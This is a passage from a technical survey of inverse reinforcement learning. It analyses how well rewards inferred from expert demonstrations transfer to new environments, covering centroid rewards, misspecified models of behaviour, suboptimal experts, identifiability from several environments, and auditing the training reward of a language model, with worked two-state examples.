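The agent staying in state 2 is an example of a general result. If an optimal expert visits every state and the target environment has no new constraints, an agent that copies the expert receives the maximum centroid reward of 1 at every step, whatever the dynamics. The planner therefore returns the expert's old policy in every such environment. The Boltzmann centroid has the same property. It gives the expert's most frequent action in each state a reward of 0 and all other actions negative rewards, so always taking the most frequent action is optimal in every environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove both statements and describe them as transferring the old environment's optimal policy to the new one, where it can perform badly if the dynamics have changed.

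By contrast, an agent that plans with the soft-optimal centroid seeks out states where the expert almost always takes the same action, because log π(a|s) is close to 0 there and clearly negative where the expert's choices vary. For example, a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 whose reward is either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (1, −18, 2, 2) almost always stays in state 1 and chooses evenly in state 2. The centroid is (−0.02, −3.96, −0.69, −0.69). In the target environment, it values staying in state 2 at −6.9 and moving at −0.9, so the agent moves. This is right under (1, 0, 0, 0) but has a regret of 9 under (1, −18, 2, 2), because the expert's even choice in state 2 shows only that the two actions are equally good, not that the state is bad.

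For optimal and Boltzmann experts, then, planning with the centroid can improve on copying the expert only when the agent can't do so fully, either because a constraint rules out some of the expert's actions or because the agent starts in a state the demonstrations don't cover.

### Reversed arrows on a grid

The simulations in the 2025 version of the paper focus on such cases. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent can move in four directions or stay in its cell. In the target environment, the directions are reversed, so an agent that chooses "right" moves left. Some simulations also change the starting cell or the discount factor, or forbid certain cells. To study the exact centroids, Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows the expert's policy in every cell the expert visits.

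They compare the centroid policy with a "mimic" policy, whose occupancy measure in the target environment is as close as possible to the expert's in the source environment. They measure closeness by the sum of absolute differences and require the mimic policy to satisfy any constraints. The two policies are quite similar for all three models of behaviour, since both repeat the expert's actions in the same cells where possible.

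An agent that starts outside the expert's cells returns to them under either the mimic policy or the centroid policy. The mimic policy leads it to the cells where the expert spent the most time, while the centroid policy leads it to any cell the expert visited. In one simulation, forbidden cells block part of the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes around them under the mimic policy but goes to closer cells under the soft-optimal centroid policy. At 0.99, it goes around them under both policies.

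Suppose an optimal expert chooses "right" in three neighbouring cells and stops in a fourth. The agent starts in the first cell, but with the arrows reversed. To reach the fourth cell, it must choose "left" three times without reward, and then earns 1 at every step. It could also choose "right" in the first cell, which repeats the expert's action and earns 1 but moves the agent one cell to the left, and then return, which earns 1/5.

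| Discount factor in the target | Go to the fourth cell | Step back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 17.1 | 12.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the agent steps back and forth and never reaches the fourth cell, which may have been the expert's goal. This happens because the centroid rewards the agent for choosing "right", wherever that leads. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent goes to the fourth cell and stops there, as the expert did.

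Lazzati and Metelli also tried two simpler methods. One copies the expert in visited cells and acts at random elsewhere, which produced largely meaningless behaviour in the target environment. The other represents best-case methods by planning with a randomly chosen reward, and its policies were largely unrelated to the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli report that the random advantages in this second test range from −0.5 to 0.5, but no consistent reward gives an avoided action a positive advantage. Unless the range is a misprint, many of the rewards in this test did not explain the expert's behaviour.

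The simulations specify how the expert acts but include no true reward, so they can't measure regret. According to the abstract of the published version, they illustrate how the expert's behaviour relates to the behaviour the method produces. Agreement with the mimic policy shows that the centroid leads to a form of imitation, which in a new environment can have the same weakness as Abbeel and Ng's method.

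### Does equal weighting justify the centroid?

The feasible set of an optimal expert is an unbounded cone, so it has no average until we cut it off, and the average then depends on where we cut. Both priors are uniform over rewards and differ only in their boundaries. Someone who thinks of a reward as a list of immediate payoffs might limit those payoffs, while someone who thinks in terms of long-run values might limit the values instead. In the two-state example, these two limits lead to opposite actions.

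If the learner has seen the expert in every state, weighting policies equally can't determine which of these boundaries to choose. The learner then averages only over the rewards consistent with one policy, so the total weight of the other policies doesn't matter. We could make the hypercube prior weight policies equally too, by dividing its weights by the volume that each policy gets. The average for the expert's policy would still be (0.52, −0.05, 0.05, −0.48), and the agent would still move. A theorem in the paper's appendix similarly implies that giving different weights to different policies in the new set changes the centroid only in states the expert did not visit.

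Equal weighting also depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, where the agent chooses between two actions in the first state and has only one action in the second. In the source environment, every action keeps the agent where it is. In the target environment, action 2 moves it from the first state to the second. As γ tends to 1, with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, the two policies have equal weight in the source, but in the target, action 1 is best under a third of the rewards in the same set and action 2 under two thirds. The learner acts in the target environment, so it is not obvious why equal weighting in the source should be the standard.

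The hypercube is fair in a different sense, because it gives every deterministic policy the same expected volume when we draw the dynamics at random. The two-state world favours moving because of its particular dynamics, and other worlds favour other policies. The equal-volume result does not extend to noisy experts.

### An imitation reward with a new justification

The optimal-expert centroid resembles rewards that researchers already use to train agents to imitate an expert. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, describe rewarding a learner for staying close to the demonstrations as a common and intuitive strategy. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the resemblance to methods that reward an agent for keeping to the expert's states and actions, but reply that those methods are specific to imitation, whereas the centroid comes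 from a criterion for new environments and constraints.

The soft-optimal centroid, log π, is harder to defend because Fu and colleagues found in 2017 that this reward transfers badly and warned against it. Lazzati and Metelli reply that Fu and colleagues obtained a better reward only by adding assumptions that shrink the feasible set. They argue that without such assumptions log π is a principled choice, because planning with it minimises the average error.

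The reply's mathematics is correct, but its average is over their own set of rewards, and the true reward may be far from typical of that set. In the 2017 experiments with random worlds, the reward depended only on the state. Such rewards are a vanishingly small part of a set that also contains every way of rewarding individual actions, so log π can have the lowest average regret over the set and still do badly in those worlds.

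## Imperfect experts and wrong assumptions about them (2017–2026)

Every guarantee based on the feasible set assumes that the true reward is in it. If the expert does not act on its reward as the learner assumes, the true reward may lie outside the set. A worst-case policy or a centroid is then computed from rewards that do not include the true one.

### Behaviour without any assumption about rationality

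In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about how well the expert pursues its reward. They explained the expert's policy π with a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains the policy if p(R) = π.

Every reward then explains every policy, because we can pick the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The expert that stays in state 1 of the two-state world might prefer state 2 but plan too badly to get there. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because some planner also returns its policies in those environments whatever the reward is.

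No policy is guaranteed low regret under this much ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which has a short proof when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Changing the sign of a reward changes the sign of every return, so a policy's regret under r plus its regret under −r equals the difference between the best and worst returns under r. For the r that makes this difference largest, one of the two regrets is at least half the difference. In the target environment of the two-state example, the largest difference is 20, so every policy risks a regret of at least 10.

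An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three pairs always fit:

- a planner that ignores the reward and returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

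Each needs little more than a description of π. Any other explanation must contain that description too, since running its planner on its reward produces π, so no explanation can be much shorter than these three. (The reward in the second pair is also the closed-form centroid for an optimal expert who visits every state.)

They also argue that the explanation a person would find sensible is longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and all such comparisons depend on the programming language. But even without the conjecture, simplicity is not enough to identify the sensible pair. Any sensible pair can be changed, with only a few more symbols, into one in which the expert has the opposite reward and is equally good at minimising it.

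In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. A learner needs such assumptions too, and the three standard models of behaviour are examples.

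### Which errors a model of behaviour tolerates

The standard models of expert behavior are only approximations, so it matters how wrong they can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered a learner that finds a reward explaining the observed policy under one model, while the expert follows another. They asked when this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the source environment, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies the same way.

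| Model the learner assumes | Other experts for which the best policies come out right | Other experts for which the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann experts with a different β |
| Soft-optimal | no simple description | soft-optimal experts with a different λ |

A wrong β or λ is harmless because it only rescales the feasible set. Each consistent reward is a shaping term plus an advantage term proportional to β or λ. Doubling β doubles the advantage term, and the shaping term can be anything, so the new feasible set is the old one with every reward doubled. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best, in the source environment or any other. A wrong β matters only if the learner also limits the size of the rewards.

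Confusing the two noisy models can lead a learner to choose a worse policy. Take the reward (0.5, 0, 1, −1) in the two-state source environment, with γ = 0.9. Moving to state 2 is worth 9, and staying in state 1 forever is worth 5. A soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 nevertheless stays in state 1 with a probability of about 55 per cent at each step, because it loses little reward by randomising there, whereas in state 2 it loses 2 each time it chooses action 2. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the more frequent action is better, so its agent stays in state 1 and has a regret of 4.

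The learner must also know the expert's discount factor and the dynamics of its environment. In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that an error in either can give the learned reward different best policies, but they presumed that a small error would do little damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error can do a lot of damage. However small the error in either, their theorems cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 on the earlier scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking), and 0.5 is typical of unrelated rewards. The only exception is a world where actions do not affect the next state, in which the discount factor does not matter.

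In the earlier example of a reward that depends on the discount factor, an optimal expert with the reward (1, 99, −11, −11) moves to state 2 if its discount factor is 0.89. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 wrongly infers that moving is optimal at 0.9, where under the true reward moving is worth 0 and staying is worth 10. If performance is judged by the expert's own discount factor, the learner still does well in the source environment, because planning with the learned reward and the wrong discount factor reproduces the expert's behaviour. But the learned reward is wrong, and it can lead to poor behaviour under other dynamics. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner can easily make this mistake when the experts are people.

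A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 stays in state 1 with probability 0.525 under the reward (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and 0.498 under (−0.01, 0, 0, 0). These policies are almost the same, but the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them large without changing the behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including both noisy models, has this weakness.

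This theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because the distance measures which policies are better under a reward, not how much better they are. A learner that confuses the two rewards above loses at most 0.1 in the source environment, where the expert is nearly indifferent. The theorems about the discount factor and the dynamics are more worrying, but they also concern the worst case over all rewards. For example, if the learner knows that only a single transition earns a positive reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

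### Bounds instead of a model

If a learner knows that an expert's performance is within some distance of optimal, it can narrow down the possible rewards without specifying how the expert makes mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding data from such imperfect experts to data from an optimal expert shrinks the feasible set.

Suppose the only candidate rewards in the two-state example are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9, −1, 1, 0). Both are consistent with an optimal expert that stays in state 1. A second expert, whose regret is known to be at most 2, moves to state 2 and plays action 1 there. Its regret is 10 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so only the second reward remains possible. Under that reward, an agent that starts in state 2 of the target environment should stay there.

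This works only because there are so few candidate rewards. The reward (0.9, 8, 0, −1) differs from the surviving one by potential shaping, so the second expert's regret is again 1. But in the target environment, staying in state 2 is worth 0 under this reward, and moving to state 1 is worth 7.1. Kim and colleagues prove that an expert's loss equals the sum of −A(s, a) over all state-action pairs, weighted by how often the expert visits them. The loss therefore depends on the reward only through the advantages A, so bounds on losses in the source environment give no information about the state values V, which the learner needs in a new environment.

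Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. They consider rewards that are never negative and add up to 1, and measure an expert's suboptimality as its regret times 1 − γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Expert k has occupancy measure dₖ and a declared bound εₖ. As with the compatibility score, a reward r explains all the experts if there are numbers v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and

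(1 − γ) v(s₀) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every expert k.

The same numbers v work for every expert, because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not on who is acting. Each expert adds only one linear constraint.

A new expert shrinks this joint set exactly when some reward in it would make the new expert's suboptimality exceed its bound. Otherwise the set stays the same. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let m be the number of state-action pairs that earlier experts visited, and α the share of the new expert's occupancy that falls on other pairs. If the new expert's bound is below α/m, the set shrinks. The proof uses the reward that assigns 1/m to each pair already visited and zero to all others. All the earlier experts are optimal under this reward, while the new expert is suboptimal by α/m.

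This condition is sufficient but often far too strict. If earlier experts have visited 400 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, the new bound must be below 0.0005.

### How close the joint set comes to the optimal expert's

Two theorems compare the joint set with the feasible set that an optimal expert would have given. Both assume that the declared bounds are correct and measure the gap as the largest suboptimality of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the joint set.

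According to the first theorem, the gap is small if some weighted average of the experts behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small average bound. If d is the averaged occupancy measure, ε the averaged bound and d⋆ the optimal occupancy measure, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d⋆‖₁ + ε,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. Under any reward in the joint set, the averaged behaviour loses at most ε. No entry of the reward exceeds 1, so replacing d by d⋆ changes the return by at most ‖d − d⋆‖₁.

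The second theorem doesn't require the experts to resemble the optimal policy. Take any bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires another reward, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and an expert k with two properties. Under that other reward, the expert's loss is within δ of its bound. And the optimal policy's lead over the expert is larger under the bad reward. Under the bad reward, the expert's loss is then

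The loss of the optimal policy, the increase in the lead, and the expert's loss under the other reward add up to more than δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ.

This violates the expert's bound, so the bad reward is not in the joint set. If the requirement holds for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of experts can be enough.

They present this as a guarantee that needs good coverage but no nearly optimal expert. However, a small gap is impossible without an expert whose bound is small. If every bound in the two-state example is at least 0.5, the reward (0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125) satisfies every expert's constraint, because its entries differ by at most 0.5 and so no policy can lose more than 0.5. But if the optimal policy is to stay in state 1, that policy loses 0.45 under this reward, however many experts there are. The theorem's proof is valid, but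 its requirement cannot hold for a small δ in such cases.

The difficulty arises because adding the same number to every entry of a reward and rescaling the result makes every loss smaller without changing anyone's preferences. Every possible reward, even the opposite of the true one, therefore has an equivalent version in the joint set unless some expert has a bound of exactly 0. The bounds limit how strongly a reward in the set can favour a wrong policy, but not which policy it favours.

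### Picking the reward that separates experts from a baseline

The rule for choosing a reward from the joint set therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues compare the experts with a deliberately poor baseline policy, as the 2024 linear programming framework did, and maximise

r · (average of the experts' occupancy measures − occupancy measure of the baseline)

over the joint set. This excludes the constant reward whenever another reward in the set favours the experts over the baseline. In the two-state example, with one optimal expert that stays in state 1 and a random baseline, the rule selects (1, 0, 0, 0). Ng and Russell's margin rule selects the same reward for a moderate penalty, and the choice is no better justified in a new environment here than it was there.

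The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals as possible shortcuts. Each expert used the portals it knew and otherwise took the best route without portals. The learner received 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each expert. The error measured how suboptimal the truly optimal policy was under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| What the experts know | Number of experts | Error with the joint set | Error with maximum entropy |
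|---|---|---|---|
| Expert k knows k portals | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each expert knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the harder case, no expert knows more than one portal, yet the joint set's error falls by almost 90%. Maximum entropy hardly improves because it fits the pooled behaviour, and at any portal 19 of the 20 experts don't know the shortcut. Kim and colleagues construct worst cases of this effect. If one expert almost always takes the right action and enough others always take a wrong one, the fitted reward ranks the wrong action higher. In the joint set, each bad expert can have a bound of 1, which excludes no reward functions, so their demonstrations do not override the good expert's.

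The second experiment applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each task was an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five artificial experts knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The joint-set method did so 63.7 per cent of the time with one expert and 75.2 per cent with five, and averaged 70.2 per cent overall. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, less than the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

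The comparison favours the new method because its baseline policy wrote "unknown" for every tool, so the selection rule could learn what a mistake looks like, while maximum entropy had no such information. Neither experiment changed the dynamics after learning, so they show that the method can recover good behaviour from flawed demonstrations, but they do not show that its rewards transfer.

### Where the bounds come from

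A declared bound that is too low can exclude the true reward, or even every reward, while one that is too high has no effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often unknown and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. In the grid experiment, they gave every expert a bound of 0.1, whether it knew one portal or all 20. Used this way, the bound is a setting to tune, and tuning it requires some other way to tell whether the result is good.

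Even someone who knows the experts well may find it hard to state a bound on their suboptimality, because the bound's meaning depends on the scale of the reward. The expert that moves to state 2 has a suboptimality of 1 under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.2 under (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A bound of 0.5 therefore excludes the first reward and keeps the second, although both express the same preferences.

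It may be easier to say which of two experts is better. If expert i outperforms expert j by at least c > 0, the reward must satisfy r · (dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ c, which is another linear constraint. Unlike an upper bound on suboptimality, this constraint excludes the constant reward and every reward that ranks the two experts in the wrong order. Failed demonstrations can also be informative, for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues cite Shiarlis and colleagues (2016), who showed that combining them with successful ones can reduce the ambiguity.

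### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models with a reward that someone examining the finished model may not know. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer this reward by comparing how two versions of a model respond to the same prompt. The expert is a version trained to avoid toxic text, and the baseline is the version before that training. The method treats the expert's response as the preferred one.

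Each response is a single action, so there are no dynamics and no later rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the response o. The probability that response o⁺ is preferred to o⁻ is

1 / (1 + exp(−c θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))),

with a fixed constant c. As in earlier Bayesian methods, the result is a probability distribution over the weights θ, and its width represents the remaining ambiguity. Bou and colleagues process the data in five rounds, each of which starts from the distribution that the previous round produced.

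They tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The true reward was the score of a toxicity classifier, so they could check the results against it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round, and the inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text. They then trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to exploit the reward's flaws and produced repetitive, off-topic text that broke off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. On a second task, judging which response is more helpful, the inferred reward agreed with the expert on about 73 per cent of pairs.

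The training test is good evidence that the later rewards are usable on similar prompts. The narrowing is weaker evidence that the ambiguity is gone, because the method approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. The exact distribution stays wide for each individual weight, but the approximation makes both look nearly certain. If a new kind of prompt separates the two features, the inferred reward can be wrong even though the approximation shows little uncertainty.

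Bou and colleagues report that five rounds produce a far narrower distribution than one, with similar accuracy, which raises the same doubt. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, so if both versions used the same data, the extra certainty comes from the approximation.

Bou and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the reward rises with a response's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This makes the uncertainty useful as a warning sign, but the correlation arises largely because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on responses with extreme features. They acknowledge that such a simple reward may not capture complex behaviour, and that the method depends on how well the features represent the text.

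## Demonstrations from several environments (2016–2026)

Demonstrations from one environment leave part of the reward undetermined, however accurately the learner models the expert. The learner can find out more by observing the same expert under other dynamics. The true reward lies in the intersection of the feasible sets from all the environments, so a new environment can rule out rewards that the earlier ones could not.

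In the two-state example, the reward functions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) explain the same behaviour in the source environment. If an optimal expert starts in state 2 of the target environment and moves to state 1, only the first remains possible. But by then the learner could copy what the expert did there. The harder goal is to watch the expert in a few environments and then act well in one without demonstrations.

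### Environments as experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the agent acts. Suppose an agent in a maze always walks to cell x. Its path doesn't show whether it also values cell y a little. The learner then adds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, then y has some value, and the distances limit how much less it can be worth than x.

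Amin and Singh assume an optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. Apart from the reward's scale and an added constant, which are harmless, a learner that can set the dynamics freely can determine everything in two stages:

1. In each pair of states, the expert can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.
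2. In every other state, the expert can stay for good or accept a lottery, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the expert is indifferent gives the reward of that state on a scale from worst to best. The learner finds it by binary search, in all states at once.

For 64 states, 18 experiments are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε.

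In practice, an experimenter can usually choose only from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh's algorithm for choosing from such a list picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the feasible set's volume, whatever the expert does. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For comparison, they applied Ng and Russell's margin rule to single mazes. The best result from 100 random mazes and a range of penalties still had an error of more than 5 in the estimated reward of at least one cell.

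### Learning from objections

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person. Each task has its own dynamics and a known task reward R, such as a reward for parking a car. The person also has a reward θ that is the same in every task, such as a reward for courtesy to other drivers, and wants the agent to maximise θ + R. The known task rewards fix the scale of θ, so only a constant remains undetermined.

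If the agent can choose the tasks, it can again use binary search. In each state, the person can stay or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0, and stays if θ + R is positive. If every entry of θ lies between −1 and 1, the agent can find them all to within 0.01 by varying R over seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

More often, the agent has to take the tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each one, and if the policy's regret is above ε, the person objects and demonstrates a better one. Amin and colleagues bound the number of objections, even if an adversary picks the tasks. Their agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible, and plans with its centre c. Write d for the occupancy measure of the agent's policy and d⋆ for that of the person's. When the person objects,

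(θ + R) · (d⋆ − d) > ε, but (c + R) · (d⋆ − d) ≤ 0,

because the agent's policy was optimal for c + R. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (θ − c) · (d⋆ − d) > ε. The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and encloses what is left in a new, smaller ellipsoid. It never discards rewards within ε/2 of θ, so the volume cannot shrink forever. With N unknown entries, there are at most

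2N(N + 1) log(4√N/ε)

objections, or about 1,065 for N = 10 and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, an adversary can force a number of objections on the order of N log(1/ε).

The guarantee covers tasks that nobody has demonstrated, but it limits only how often the agent fails, not when or how badly. It also depends on a person who notices every bad policy. The agent may never identify θ. For example, if every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

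### When two environments are enough

An optimal expert's behavior constrains the reward only through inequalities. For example, an expert that leaves state 2 of the target environment rules out the rewards (1, −0.9v, 0.1v, 0.1v) with v above 10, but no others in that family. A soft-optimal expert reveals more. Cao and colleagues proved that its policies in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition was hard to check, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can check directly.

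In each environment, the reward is a shaping term plus λ log π. Both environments share the same reward, so

V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + λ log π(a|s) = V′(s) − γ′ Σ p′(s′|s, a) V′(s′) + λ log π′(a|s)

for every state and action, where V′, γ′, p′ and π′ belong to the second environment. With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. A constant added to the reward changes both sets of values without changing behaviour, so the equations can fix at most 2n − 1 combinations of the unknowns. Write E − γP for the matrix that turns the values V into the shaping term on the left, and E − γ′P′ for the one on the right. The condition is then

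rank [ E − γP, E − γ′P′ ] = 2n − 1.

In other words, the two environments must have only constant shaping terms in common. A similar condition, with 3n − 1, applies to three environments.

The source and target environments of the two-state example meet the condition, with a rank of 3. Suppose γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), which the learner doesn't know. In the source, the expert chooses evenly in state 2, where both actions lead to the same place, so r21 = r22. In the target, the expert leaves state 2 with probability 0.665 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.844. The log-odds of leaving state 2 are

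log(0.665/0.335) = r22 − r21 + 0.9 (V(1) − V(2)) = 0.686.

The two rewards cancel, so V(1) − V(2) = 0.762. The reward formula then gives

r11 − r21 = 0.1 × 0.762 + log 0.844 − log 0.335 = 1.

The same calculation gives r12 − r21 = 0. The reward is therefore (1, 0, 0, 0) plus a constant, and the learner can plan with it in any third environment.

Demonstrations under a second discount factor, with the same dynamics, would also have been enough to distinguish the two reward functions. With γ = 0.8, a soft-optimal expert moves from state 1 to state 2 about 7 per cent of the time under (1, 0, 0, 0) and almost never under (1, −18, 2, 2).

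Rolland and colleagues also describe a case in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. If part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the expert's actions, the expert's reward for sunshine doesn't affect its behavior. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent can't influence the weather in the target environment either. A learner therefore doesn't need exact identification. For a soft-optimal expert, it is enough that every shaping term common to the observed environments is also a shaping term in the target. Restricting the reward to a few known features also makes identification easier.

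### Why the rank condition is not enough with finite data

The rank condition is either true or false, and a tiny difference between two environments can make it true. Suppose the second environment matches the source except that action 2 in state 2 leads to state 1 one per cent of the time. The rank is again 3, but the expert chooses action 2 in state 2 with probability 0.507 under (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.464 under (1, −18, 2, 2). A learner needs about 1,400 observed choices to tell these two reward functions apart with a 5 per cent error rate. In the target environment, where the action always leads to state 1, the probabilities are 0.665 and 0.0001, and three choices are enough.

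*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, contains an example in which the learner gets the reward exactly backwards. Of two states, only one gives a reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action slightly changes the odds of reaching the rewarded state. The rank condition holds, but both experts act almost at random, so the true reward and its negative explain them almost equally well. In a third environment, the agent can stay in the unrewarded state or move permanently to the rewarded one. Planning with the negative reward then gives an average regret of 4.81. (The paper's formula for the third environment has the two states the wrong way round, but 4.81 is correct for this version.)

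Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms form an n-dimensional linear space of directions in which the reward can change without changing the expert's behavior. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. It is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to this shared one. Each later angle, up to the largest, is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in each space.

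With two states, the spaces are planes that meet along a line, and the second angle, θ₂, is the angle between them. Finite data from each environment place the true reward within some distance e of that environment's plane. The region within e of both planes is small when the angle is wide, but it becomes long and thin as the angle narrows, and the error can be as large as e/sin(θ₂/2). The second angle is about 32 degrees for the source and target environments, and half a degree for the source and the environment with the one per cent chance.

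This leads to a guarantee for every possible target environment. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the regret in the target is at most

ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ₂/2) ),

where the constant C > 0 depends on the problem and regret includes the entropy term. Going from 32 degrees to half a degree raises the angle's contribution to the bound by a factor of about 4,000.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. The bound is about 10¹⁹ times ε̂ even for the two-state example with the source and target as training environments, rewards between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and a random starting state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

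Their simulations support the claim that the angle matters more than they support the size of the bound. Two experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and the learner saw between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more. As the second angle grew, the learned reward worked better both with a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged actions.

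### One source and a known target

A reward learned from demonstrations in only one environment can still transfer to a similar one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that regret in the target environment is at most a constant times the larger of ε̂ and D² sin²(θmax), where D is the greatest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible and θmax is the largest principal angle between source and target. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the second term, which is small only if the two environments have similar dynamics or the learner has already narrowed down the rewards.

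Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the second term by assumption. They fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, as economists do when they set the payoff of one option to zero. This selects one reward from the feasible set, which they treat as the true reward in their guarantees. If the convention is wrong, as it can be in the two-state example, more data will not correct the resulting error.

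Given the convention, Hao and colleagues study how errors in the source affect the policy in the target. The learner has recordings of a soft-optimal expert in the source and of arbitrary behaviour in the target, so it can estimate both sets of dynamics. The obvious approach has two steps: estimate the reward, then plan with it. The first step involves solving an equation of the form q⋆ = u + γPq⋆, where u comes from the expert's policy and the convention. An imperfect solution q leaves a residual b = u + γPq − q, and the planner treats the resulting error as part of the reward. But rearranging the two equations gives

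q⋆ = q + (I − γP)⁻¹ b,

so the residual contains the information needed to correct q. Solving the source and target equations together makes this correction automatically, at least to first order. Errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

The paper's bound on regret shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The source data must also cover the states that the best policy visits in the target.

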